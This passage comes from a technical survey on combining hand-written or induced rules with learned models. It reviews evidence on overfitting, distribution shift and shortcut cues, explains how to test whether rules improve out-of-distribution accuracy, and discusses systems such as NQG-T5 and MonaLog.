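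A second strategy, take-the-best, also beat regression. It checks cues in order of validity, which is the share of correct answers a cue gives among the comparisons it can settle. It stops at the first cue that differs between the two objects and ignores the rest. On average it looked up 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression. It also beat a nearest-neighbour classifier and two methods that learn decision trees when the task was to say which of two cities is larger.

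Take-the-best computes its order of cues from training data, so it is not an example of rules outperforming learning, though people sometimes cite it as one. It estimates less than its rivals do. When Gigerenzer and Brighton made it re-estimate each cue's validity given the cues already used, its accuracy on the city task fell to the level of the more complex methods.

Their other results limit the claim. In one artificial environment, take-the-best had no bias but still predicted less accurately than the version with more estimation, because its variance was higher. Tallying tends to succeed when the outcome is hard to predict, the cues are correlated and there are at most ten cases per cue. A spam filter trained on a million labeled messages is far outside that range.

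### Simple models in a changing population

The comparisons by Dawes and by Gigerenzer and Brighton drew test cases from the same source as the training cases, so they provide evidence about overfitting but little about OOD data. Hand (2006) connects the two in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. He argues that the broad features of a population are more likely to persist than the fine ones, so fitting a complex model wastes effort on details that will have changed by the time anyone uses it.

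His example uses 92,258 personal loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained two classifiers on every other customer among the first 5,000 to predict who would default. One was linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes with a single weighted sum, and the other was a decision tree. He then applied both to the remaining customers in order, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, so the bank could not have known the training customers' outcomes, or started using either model, until about that point.

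This is evidence about a shift, but it compares a simple learned model with a complex one. The shift also only erased the simple model's disadvantage. A hand-written rule may be as coarse as Hand's linear classifier and therefore as stable, or it may describe a narrow detail, such as the wording of one advertising campaign, and go out of date within weeks.

Other statisticians disputed how general the pattern was. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, had expected a richer set of examples in which complex models fail. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that a method can be overhyped and still be important progress. Hand accepted that there had been substantial advances. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), he also accepted Friedman's example of reading zip codes, where complex classifiers do much better, but added that the data for that task are probably "fairly static". On that view, the case for simple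 methods depends on how much the population changes over time. Complex models have also improved enormously since 2006, so we can't infer today's gaps from the ones Hand measured.

### People can overfit too

Awasthi and colleagues observe that people often write rules only after inspecting examples, and they built their method around this habit. Each of the 68 question rules generalises one of the 68 labelled questions. A different 68 questions would have produced different rules, so this rule set has variance, and the person who reads the examples is part of the fitting procedure. The rule writer's knowledge from outside the examples protects such rules from overfitting, but that knowledge varies by writer and task.

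Krukrubo and colleagues describe another expert error, which they call "cognitive overfitting". People overestimate how often memorable events occur, so an expert may write complicated "anxiety rules" for rare cases and miss broader patterns. In their experiment on customers leaving a company, a system with eight expert rules scored 92.90%, one with four of those rules plus mined rules scored 94.00%, and one with only mined rules scored 75.15%.

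The experiment is weak evidence for the diagnosis. The better system had fewer expert rules but also had mined rules, so either change could explain the difference of 1.1 points, or about 22 of the 2,000 test customers. A prediction counts as correct only if both its label and its explanation are right. The rules define the explanations, so changing the rules also changed the task. The researchers chose the four rules by measuring how many departing customers each one covered and how little the rules overlapped, which is also a way of fitting the rule set to data.

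Removing rules that rarely apply can also make the system less robust to distribution shift. If a price rise or a new competitor makes a rare situation common, the rule for it may become one of the most useful.

### Relations that stop holding

A rule can have no variance and still be wrong. In an example from Awasthi and colleagues, an annotator sees the search "chinese restaurants" and writes a rule that any word ending in "-ese" or "-ian" before "restaurants" names a cuisine. The rule handles "Japanese" and "Italian" but also labels "these" as a cuisine in "these restaurants". The question rule based on the housewarming party is also too broad. Its pattern accepts "what does" as well as "how do", so it would treat "What does NASA stand for?" as a request for a description, although the dataset has a separate category for abbreviations.

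Their remedy assumes that each rule is reliable near the example that inspired it and less reliable further away. A second neural network estimates, for each rule and each input, whether the rule is being applied too broadly, and the system ignores the rule if so. The network learns from the original examples, on which the rule must fire, and from labelled examples that the rule gets wrong. This raised the precision of the question rules from 64% to 98%, and precision was then above 91% on all five datasets.

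But the limits of the rules are now learned parameters. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the test results don't show whether the limits would suit questions from another source. A designer who repairs rules this way gives up some of the resistance to overfitting that rules might offer, though rules as imprecise as these may have offered little.

In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic. They consider better generalisation to OOD data a promising hypothesis, and say research should test how far the benefit depends on whether the encoded knowledge is valid in the new setting. They warn that incorrect or overly strict constraints can worsen performance.

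One kind of system they cite learned to sort short lists and then sorted longer ones. Another went from adding short numbers to adding long ones, and from solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with few disks to solving it with more. The rules of addition are exactly as true for ten digits as for two, but no rule about spam or pneumonia is guaranteed to stay valid when the data change.

### When the hand-written cue is the shortcut

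Some plausible rules are shortcuts from the start. For the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, a reasonable person might propose that it probably does if all its words occur in the first. This rule works well on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, but fails on "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog".

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used such cues in the opposite way to a hybrid. They first built a small model that could use only the suspect cue. They chose its features by hand, such as the share of words the two sentences have in common, and fitted its weights to the training data. They then trained the main model together with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label:

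combined probability ∝ main model's probability × cue model's probability

Training adjusted only the main model, and at test time they used the main model alone.

Suppose there are two labels and the cue model assigns 90% probability to the correct one. If the main model is undecided, at 50%, the combined probability of the correct label is 90%. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.11, compared with 0.69 without the cue model, so training does little to teach the main model the cue. Where the cue model assigns the correct label only 10%, the main model must assign it more than 90% to bring the combined probability above 50%. Most of the learning therefore happens on the cases the cue gets wrong.

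The table shows results for this method. In HANS, every word in the second sentence also appears in the first. Adversarial SQuAD is a reading test with a misleading sentence added to each passage, and the suspect cue is that the answer lies in the sentence most similar to the question. For TriviaQA-CP, the researchers withheld all questions about locations from training and tested on them. VQA-CP consists of questions about pictures, and the usual answers differ between training and testing. For example, the usual answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. The scores are accuracy for HANS and VQA-CP, F1 for SQuAD and the share of exactly matching answers for TriviaQA-CP.

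| OOD test | OOD score, ordinary training | OOD score, cue trained out | Home score, ordinary training | Home score, cue trained out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.9 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.5 | 44.4 | 80.6 | 78.2 |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations | 41.2 | 44.4 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| VQA-CP | 39.2 | 39.9 | not given | not given |

A variant that learns how much weight to give the cue on each input did much better on VQA-CP, scoring 48.7. On HANS, giving more weight to the training examples the cue got wrong reached 69.2, though results varied a lot between runs. The OOD scores on HANS and SQuAD remain far below the in-distribution scores, so removing one known cue solves only part of the problem.

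Removing the word-overlap cue lowered the MNLI score by 1.2 points, so someone testing on MNLI would have concluded that the cue was useful and might well have added it to a hybrid as a rule. On HANS, a rule that fires whenever all the words overlap would fire on every pair and always give the same answer.

The experiment is also some evidence for the value of human knowledge, because people recognised which cues would not hold up on new data. Clark and colleagues knew this largely because earlier researchers had built tests to expose those cues. An expert writing rules for a new hospital or a new language has no such tests.

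### Mistakes on the same inputs

A rule can help only where the model is wrong. Suppose the rules cover 1,000 inputs, and the rules and the model each get 100 wrong. The possible gain depends on how many inputs both get wrong.

| Both wrong | Only the model wrong | Only the rules wrong | Accuracy with rules first | Accuracy with a perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 90% | 100% |
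| 10 | 90 | 90 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 95% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

The rules and the model are each wrong on a tenth of the inputs, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same input about 10 times. A perfect gate could then remove nine tenths of the model's errors. If all the mistakes coincide, no combiner can improve on the model. Putting the rules first gains nothing in any row, because the rules are no more accurate than the model.

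Rules and learned models are likely to make some of the same errors. A rule that looks for "guaranteed gift" and a model that counts words use the same evidence, so when spammers change their spelling, both lose it in the same messages. A model trained with the rules in its loss will also copy some of their mistakes, which may be why Awasthi and colleagues gained only slightly by adding the rules' votes to such a model's predictions. Rules that use information the model doesn't have, such as the sender's address when the model reads only the message text, are more likely to fail on different inputs from the model.

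Overlap also distorts a weighted sum. The derivation that Clark and colleagues give for their product of probabilities shows when adding evidence is correct. If two pieces of evidence are independent given the label, then

odds from both = odds from the first × odds from the second ÷ odds before any evidence

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The model gives odds of 9 to 1 for spam based on the phrase "guaranteed gift", and a rule about the same phrase gives the same odds. Multiplying them gives 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%. But both estimates rely on the same evidence, so the correct probability is still 90%. Fitting the weights jointly corrects this double counting on the training data, but it creates another problem.

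### A combiner that learns to ignore the rules

Take a weighted sum with one rule, logit p = f(x) + w r(x), and fit the weight w by logistic regression after training the model f. Let y_i be 1 if training message i is spam and 0 if it is legitimate, and let p_i be the predicted probability of spam. The log-likelihood, which the fit tries to raise, changes with w at the rate

Σ (y_i − p_i) r(x_i)

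Only messages on which the rule fires contribute, and each contributes the model's remaining error on that message. If the model already fits the training labels almost perfectly, every term is close to zero, so w barely moves from zero.

For example, suppose the rule fires on 40 training messages and 38 of them are spam, so its precision is 95%. Suppose also that the model gives the correct label a probability of 99.9% on all 40. At w = 0 the rate is 38 × 0.001 − 2 × 0.001 = 0.036. With a common penalty on large weights, w²/2, the fitted weight is about 0.035. If the rule fires on a new message to which the model assigns a 10% probability of spam, the hybrid raises that probability to 10.3%.

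Now suppose the model had given each of those 40 messages a probability of 50%. With the same penalty, the same rule would get a weight of about 2.15, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 49%. The rule is equally good in both cases, and its weight differs only because of how well the model fits the training data. A model that has memorised those data will therefore leave the rule with as little weight as a model that has learned patterns that generalise.

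Without the penalty, the best weight in the first case would be about 1.5. Reaching it would raise the total log-likelihood by only about 0.02, compared with about 20 for the undecided model, so training that stops early may never get there. Even a weight of 1.5 would be far too small to overturn a model that is 99.9% sure of the wrong label, because that model's log-odds score against the rule is 6.9. Fitting w on held-out data helps only partly because, as with a learned gate, those data still come from the training source.

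Clark and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. When they gave the cue model a learned weight, training often pushed that weight close to zero. On Adversarial SQuAD, with a version of the cue adapted to the misleading sentences, the weight averaged 0.13 and the F1 on the altered passages was 42.3, no better than with ordinary training. The main model had presumably learned the cue itself. Adding a penalty that forced the cue model to have an influence raised the average weight to 5.16 and the F1 to 51.8, though 51.8 is an optimistic estimate because they chose the penalty's strength on the test set. On VQA-CP, the weight did not collapse, and it closely followed the cue's accuracy on each question.

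A fixed combination can also fail if the model is trained with it. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues added an artificial cue to sentence pairs. The cue usually matched the label but was random in a fifth of the examples, and a second marker identified those examples. When the cue model's influence was fixed, the main model learned to cancel it whenever the marker appeared. It gave the label suggested by the cue a probability of 22.5%, below the neutral 33%. OOD accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 75.8% when the weight was learned. Training the model separately and adding the rules afterwards avoids this problem, because the model has nothing to cancel during training.

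The surest way to preserve a rule's influence is to let it override the model. Marra and colleagues point out that penalties during training only make a model more likely to satisfy a constraint, whereas a separate layer at the decision stage can check each output and reject any that violate it. This guarantees only that outputs satisfy the rule as written, so the layer will enforce a wrong rule as strictly as a correct one.

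### A learned part around valid knowledge

Even a correct rule that always influences the output can fail if a learned component supplies its inputs. *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation* (Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with equations from physics instead of if-then rules. One of its systems predicts a pendulum's motion. The expert part is the standard equation for a frictionless pendulum, and a learned part adds the friction. Another learned part, the encoder, uses a short observation of the motion to estimate the pendulum's natural frequency, which the equation needs.

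The equation is valid for any frequency, but the encoder was trained only on a limited range. Two existing hybrid methods predicted well for pendulums within that range, but their performance collapsed outside it because the encoder passed wrong frequencies to the equation. A correct medical rule about a blood value could give wrong results in the same way if a learned program has to find that value in a doctor's notes and the notes come from a hospital with a different style from the training data.

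Wehenkel and colleagues' repair reuses the expert knowledge to generate training data. They choose a wider range of frequencies with experts, use the hybrid itself to simulate pendulums across that range, and retrain only the encoder on the simulations. In some cases this cut the error on OOD data by a factor of about 100. The gains were smaller on videos of a real double pendulum, where they trained on the slow end of each recording and tested on the fast beginning. The method assumes that the learned friction term remains accurate over the wider range, and its benefit disappears if the friction itself shifts too far. It also needs knowledge that can generate realistic new examples, such as an equation of motion, so it wouldn't work with a rule that only labels messages containing "guaranteed gift" as spam.

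Marra and colleagues describe a related failure, the reasoning shortcut, in which a network satisfies the rules while giving their symbols the wrong meaning. Suppose a network reads three images of digits, and its only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

Their other example is a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Both lead to the same action, so the network may learn to report pedestrians as red lights, and every decision in training will still be correct. If the same network is then used in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must stop for people, the vehicle could drive at a pedestrian while following its rules exactly. To find the error beforehand, someone would have had to compare the network's symbols with what was actually on the road, rather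 than test only the car's final decisions.

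## What a test must compare to credit the rules

If a hybrid is more accurate on OOD data than its model alone, the rules are only one possible cause. Adding almost any second predictor can make a classifier more accurate, and on a small test set one system can score higher by chance. A good test has to exclude such explanations.

### Four systems, two kinds of test data

The comparison needs four systems:

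1. the rules alone, with a default label for inputs that no rule covers
2. the model alone
3. the hybrid
4. a control that combines the model with a second learned model instead of the rules

All four should label the same inputs, both in-distribution and OOD. Testing the rules alone shows whether the hybrid needs its model, since a hybrid can beat its model without beating its rules, as Wielinga and Heyninck's sometimes did.

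Researchers often leave out the control, but it matters because combining two classifiers that make different mistakes tends to raise accuracy, whatever kind they are. For a fair comparison, the second model should train on the same data and use the same kind of combiner. It should also see the same information as the rules. If the rules check the sender's address and the model reads only the text, a hybrid's gain may show only that addresses are useful. The comparison should also account for human effort. Writing the 68 question rules took 90 minutes, which a person could have spent labelling more questions for the model.

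### Effective robustness

A classifier that is better on home data, meaning data from the training source, is usually better on new data too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated this general improvement from robustness. They tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ImageNetV2, a second test set whose makers had closely followed the original procedure, ordinary models all lost accuracy, but their home accuracy predicted their new accuracy almost perfectly. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that prediction:

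effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(home accuracy)

Here β is a line fitted to ordinary models, with both accuracies on the log-odds scale:

logit(expected OOD accuracy) = s × logit(home accuracy) + t

As an invented example, let s = 1 and t = −ln 3, so that the odds of a correct label on the new source are a third of the odds at home. A model with 90% home accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, so its expected odds on the new source are 3 to 1, or 75% accuracy. The table applies this line to five invented systems, with accuracies in per cent and differences in percentage points.

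| System | Home accuracy | OOD accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Effective robustness | OOD change from model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 70 | 68 | 43.8 | +24.2 | −7 |
| Model alone | 90 | 75 | 75.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model plus second model | 91 | 77 | 77.1 | −0.1 | +2 |
| Hybrid A | 89 | 78 | 73.0 | +5.0 | +3 |
| Hybrid B | 92 | 79 | 79.3 | −0.3 | +4 |

Hybrid A loses one point of accuracy on home data and gains three on the new source, so it counts as more robust. Hybrid B improves on both sources, but its OOD accuracy is about what any model with 92% home accuracy would reach, so its benefit is not specific to unfamiliar data. Hybrid B is still more accurate than Hybrid A on the new source, which makes it the better choice for someone who cares only about that source. It also beats the control by two points, which is some evidence that its rules helped more than a second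 model would have.

The rules alone have by far the highest effective robustness, although they are less accurate than the model on both test sets. To avoid crediting such a result, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in the last column, and call an intervention useful only if both measures are positive. Some of the real classifiers they tested did not meet both conditions. Networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but among those that used ResNet-50, a common design, the training had lowered accuracy on these frames by an average of 8.5 points.

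Fitting the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy requires many models, but they can be ones that take little compute to train. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and found that on many image tasks, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests fell on the same line as neural networks. Models trained on random samples of as little as 1% of the training data did too. A designer can therefore get many of the points by retraining one model on smaller samples.

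These results suggest that a second learned model will rarely add effective robustness. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this directly by averaging the predictions of four image classifiers at a time. The averages were more accurate on OOD data than their members, but only by as much as their home accuracy predicted, even when the four networks had different designs. In one comparison, a single larger network matched the group of four and improved on mostly the same images. The study covers only neural networks, so it doesn't show what happens when one member is a rule set not fitted to the training data. If a hybrid had higher OOD accuracy than its home accuracy predicted, and the control did not, that would be good evidence for the rules.

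### When home accuracy predicts little

Sometimes accuracy on familiar data doesn't predict accuracy on new data, so there is no trend for a hybrid to beat. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. A hybrid that scored 90% there might look impressive if it were compared with only one model, even if that score would be ordinary among ten.

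The relationship between home and OOD accuracy also varies across language tasks. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that OOD accuracy rose linearly with home accuracy when models judged whether reviews were positive or found names in text. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, OOD accuracy first fell as home accuracy rose, and recovered only later. They suspect that models first learn shortcuts such as word overlap and later stop relying on them. For one pair of toxic-comment datasets, OOD accuracy kept falling as home accuracy rose. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this negative relationship.

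A single figure for effective robustness means little in these cases, so it is better to report the raw scores of all four systems over several rounds of training.

### Faults that inflate the gain

The most direct way to inflate a gain is to let the rule writers see the test domain. If they first read fifty messages from the new source, their rules will include its phrases and will have higher coverage and precision there than on a source the writers have never seen. If the model wasn't also given those messages, the test partly measures access to data.

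The rules can still draw on general knowledge. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, draw a similar boundary for image tests. One of their datasets consists of handwritten digits rotated by various angles, and they consider it off-limits to add rotated digits to the training data. Where the domains differ for natural reasons, they find it sensible to use prior knowledge. By that standard, a spam expert may use everything they know about spam, but not the test mail. Freezing the rules before anyone collects the OOD data would enforce this.

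Choosing the best of several hybrids by their test-set accuracy is a subtler fault, because it inflates the winner's score. Suppose developers try 20 hybrids, all with a true accuracy of 75%, on 400 OOD inputs. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 79% on average. The inflation would be smaller in practice because all the hybrids label the same inputs, but a model tested in only one version would get no such advantage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this selection as valid benchmarking, and they ask researchers who use it to disclose it and limit how often they consult the test domain.

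Choosing on home data avoids the leak but can select the wrong system, as in the invented example, where it would favour Hybrid B over Hybrid A. *OoD-Bench* (2021) warns that when shortcuts dominate the training data, very high home accuracy often goes with low accuracy elsewhere. Choosing on a handful of unusual cases is also unreliable. In experiments on removing shortcuts, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used validation sets that mostly held only two examples of each rare group. Scores on these sets greatly overstated performance and sometimes favoured the wrong settings.

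A separate OOD source is a better basis for choosing the variant. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found that accuracy on other held-out OOD data was the strongest predictor of OOD accuracy. A careful study would therefore use one source for training, another for choosing the variant and a third for the final test.

Small samples can produce a gain by chance, especially if the two systems label different inputs. Suppose the model labels 300 of 400 messages correctly and the hybrid labels 312 of another 400 correctly. The 95% confidence interval for this 3-point gain runs from about −3 to +9. If both systems label the same 400 messages, only the messages that exactly one system labels correctly affect the difference in accuracy. If the rules corrected 16 labels and made 4 wrong, the interval shrinks to about 1 to 5 points. If they corrected 52 and made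 40 wrong, the gain is still 12 messages, but the interval runs from about −2 to +8.

Even 10,000 messages from one new company represent only one company. Training also adds randomness. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits so that their error bars would include this randomness.

The last common fault is a weak baseline, which leaves more errors for the rules to repair, as the SVMs did in Wielinga and Heyninck's experiments. Whole fields can have this problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz carefully trained a classifier with no special method for robustness, and it beat the best published results on four image collections, including one of household and office objects, where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Their comparison was not equal either, because they used a larger network than most of the earlier work, but it shows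 how easily a difference in the underlying model can be mistaken for the effect of a method.

*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for AI-text detectors. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model given ordinary training on the benchmark's examples, matched or beat specialised detectors on in-distribution data.

### Pretraining as a rival to rules

Even if adding rules improves on today's model in a fair test, that may not justify keeping them, because a better model could do as well without them. Most current models are pretrained on a large, general collection of text or images, then fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of the task.

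In the earlier invented example, the rules added 3.75 points on the new source. If they were combined with a stronger pretrained model that was 92% accurate on the inputs the rules cover, they would instead subtract half a point.

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) found that pretrained language models handled OOD text far better than earlier models, often with a much smaller gap between in-distribution and OOD scores. The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. In Taori and colleagues' image tests, only more diverse training data improved robustness to several natural shifts, yet some models trained on 100 times the usual data gained no robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites evidence that more data from the same distribution raises accuracy but not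 effective robustness. Expert rules might still add something that more of the same data would not, but more varied data could add it too.

### GLUE-X and BOSS

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how much language models' scores still dropped on unfamiliar data after pretraining. It fine-tuned pretrained models on eight standard tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. Scores fell by about 20% on average. The best model, ELECTRA-large, dropped from 89.2 to 74.6, while people who had seen only instructions and a few examples from the original datasets dropped from 87.1 to 80.1.

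Model size made little difference. The largest of the three T5 models tested had 12 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its scores fell by 17.0%, compared with 18.6% for the smallest. The human scores suggest that people know something about these tasks that the models had not learned, but not that anyone could write that knowledge down as rules.

Yuan and colleagues built the second benchmark, BOSS, from five tasks, each with one home dataset and three OOD datasets. They preferred OOD datasets that caused large drops in performance. Their sentiment model, trained on Amazon product reviews, was 90.9% accurate on its home dataset and 92.7% accurate on IMDb film reviews, so they left IMDb out. They kept a set of adversarial sentences on which the model was 47.4% accurate. A hybrid would therefore have far more errors to correct on BOSS than on IMDb.

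They also tried five published methods for improving robustness, and none was reliably better than ordinary fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues' method, which trains a model not to rely on a known cue, did worst and lowered scores on almost every dataset.

The table compares the accuracy (in per cent) of fine-tuned T5 models and gpt-3.5-turbo, a much larger OpenAI language model that received only instructions.

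| Task | Test data | Fine-tuned T5 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging reviews | Amazon (home) | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| | DynaSent, adversarial sentences | 47.4 | 74.5 |
| | SemEval, tweets | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| | SST, film reviews | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Does one text follow from another? | MNLI (home) | 89.4 | 68.8 |
| | ANLI, adversarial pairs | 36.2 | 46.8 |
| | ContractNLI, contracts | 37.1 | 50.8 |
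| | WANLI, machine-written pairs | 63.3 | 49.0 |

The larger model uses no rules, yet in five of the six OOD tests it shows the same pattern as Hybrid A, doing worse on the home data and better on the OOD data. The comparison is weakened because nobody fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on the home data, so these were not really home data for it. Yuan and colleagues also point out that a language model's pretraining text may have included the test sets, in which case its OOD scores partly reflect memorization. Only data published after a model's training ended are certain to be new to it.

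### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) reduced the risk of such leaks by using two models with public pretraining data. They fine-tuned about 700 versions and tested them on 19 OOD datasets. The choice of fine-tuning dataset affected the results more than the method of selecting examples from it. All four systems in a test of rules should therefore train on the same data, because a difference in data could hide the effect of the rules.

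Larger models have not removed the problem so far. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on real chatbot requests. Each model then answered requests from a later period, another user group or another region, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a model trained on such requests. The model without that training lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller ones.

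That figure counts lost comparisons rather than lost accuracy, and a model can lose many comparisons by small margins. It also varied widely. Across user groups and regions, models lost about 88% of comparisons and won 1% or 2%, but across time they lost 44% and won 37%. One likely reason is that the better-informed model in the comparisons across time had also trained on the earlier months, so the two models shared much of their training data.

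Detectors of AI-written text face a new distribution shift whenever a company releases a new language model. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that detectors trained on text from one language model did well on that model's text but poorly on text from others. Methods that adapted to unlabelled text from the new source did much better. A test of hand-written rules should therefore also compare them with adaptation whenever the rule writers have seen unlabelled data from the new source.

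*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* found that training on several benchmarks at once helped, but scores on a benchmark left out of training stayed far below in-distribution scores. On 10,000 texts from ten unfamiliar domains, 99.4% of the detector's probabilities were either at most 5% or at least 95%. A hybrid that applies its rules only when the model's confidence is low would almost never apply them to these texts, however many of the detector's labels were wrong.

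General-purpose models also score lower on OOD data. In *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images, GPT-4o scored 86.7% on familiar data and 74.9% and 58.9% on two OOD sets. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Seegmiller and Preum's models are small by current standards, so these results do not show how large the gap is for the strongest models of late 2026. Rules that helped one of these older models would need to be tested again with a newer one.

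## Choosing between a rule engine and a neural model in language tasks

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. It usually has three labels. If the premise is "The dog is walking", then "The animal is moving" is an entailment because it must also be true, "The dog is not moving" is a contradiction, and "The dog is hungry" is neutral because it could be either true or false.

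Logic supplies rules for part of this task, such as how "not" and "every" change what follows from a sentence. Neural models are better at recognising that two different phrases mean the same thing. Several hybrids therefore choose between a rule engine and a neural model for each input, using a fixed order, a learned gate or a condition set by hand. The best-documented fixed order comes from a related task, translating English into formal queries.

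### A grammar with a neural fallback

In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020), Shaw, Chang and colleagues built NQG-T5 for this translation task. They were interested in compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A neural model trained on "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" often fails on "jump twice".

NQG-T5 tries a grammar first. Each rule pairs a piece of English with a piece of code. For example, one rule pairs "X thrice" with X X X, where X is any phrase the grammar can translate. If the rules can build a complete, valid output, the system returns it. Otherwise, it returns the output of T5, a pretrained language model fine-tuned separately on the same examples.

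Nobody wrote this grammar by hand. An algorithm induced it from the training pairs, starting with one rule for every training example, which amounts to memorising the data. It then looks for more general rules that let it delete others. A rule for "X twice", for instance, makes separate rules for "walk twice" and "run twice" unnecessary. The algorithm accepts a new rule only if the grammar can still produce every training example and the following total falls:

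L = l_N × C_N + l_T × C_T − Σ log₂(share of derivations that give the right output)

C_N is the number of placeholders in the rules, C_T is the number of words and code symbols, and l_N and l_T are the numbers of bits needed to encode each placeholder and each word or symbol. The sum runs over the training examples and penalises a grammar that also allows wrong outputs for them. When the finished grammar allows several outputs for a new input, a trained neural network picks one.

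The preference for a short grammar protects against overfitting here because it favours rules that work in many contexts. The usual argument, that rules resist overfitting because nobody fitted them to the sample, doesn't apply.

The table gives results in per cent, using the smaller of two T5 models. SCAN consists of commands generated by a program. GeoQuery contains questions people wrote about US geography, and Spider contains questions people wrote to be translated into the database language SQL. The "new combinations" splits test familiar parts in combinations that differ as much as possible from those in training.

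| Test data | Grammar coverage | Grammar precision | T5 alone | NQG-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 100 |
| SCAN, new combinations | 100 | 100 | 15.4 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, standard split | 80.2 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 64.5 | 95.8 | 87.0 | 88.8 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.3 | 86.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 |
| GeoQuery, new combinations | 43.7 | 94.1 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
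| Spider, random split | 1.5 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
| Spider, new combinations | 0.6 | 85.7 | 60.9 | 60.8 |

The perfect scores on SCAN say little about ordinary language, because a small grammar can describe these artificial commands exactly.

The gain formula, c × (p − a), explains why the benefit varies so much on GeoQuery. For longer queries, the gain of 13.1 points implies that T5 was right on only about 56% of the questions the grammar covered. T5 rarely produced outputs much longer than the longest it had seen in training, a limit the grammar doesn't have. For new combinations, the grammar's coverage was about the same and its precision was higher, but T5 was already right on about 89% of the covered questions, so the gain was only 2.3 points, or about ten of the 440 test questions. T5 made most of its errors on questions the grammar couldn't translate, getting only about 27% of them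 right.

On Spider, the grammar rarely applies, so the hybrid is effectively T5 and the grammar does almost no harm. SQL queries don't follow the order of English phrases closely, and most of the induced rules do little more than insert table and column names.

A T5 with about 14 times as many parameters did not solve the problem. It scored 36.8% on the longer GeoQuery queries and 51.6% on the new combinations, slightly below the smaller model both times. More suitable training data helped. *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) induced a better grammar, used it to generate new training examples and fine-tuned T5 on them. The fine-tuned T5 alone then outperformed an ordinary T5 combined with the grammar at the decision stage, both on new combinations in GeoQuery and on those in SMCalFlow, a collection of requests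 to a digital assistant. Presumably the fine-tuned T5 could apply the patterns to wordings that the grammar didn't match.

Qiu and colleagues also state an assumption behind this work, that the change is a covariate shift, so a correct rule stays correct.

### Hand-coded logic with BERT as the fallback

*MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied the same design to natural language inference, with mostly hand-written rules. Its engine marks whether each word in the premise can be replaced by a more general or a more specific term. In "All schoolgirls are on the train", a more specific term can replace "schoolgirls", so the sentence entails "All happy schoolgirls are on the train". A hand-coded list ranks quantifiers, so that "every" implies "most" and "most" implies "many". WordNet supplies relations between other words.

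MonaLog makes up to two replacements and checks whether they produce the hypothesis. If it finds an entailment or a contradiction, the hybrid uses that label. Otherwise, it uses the label from BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018.

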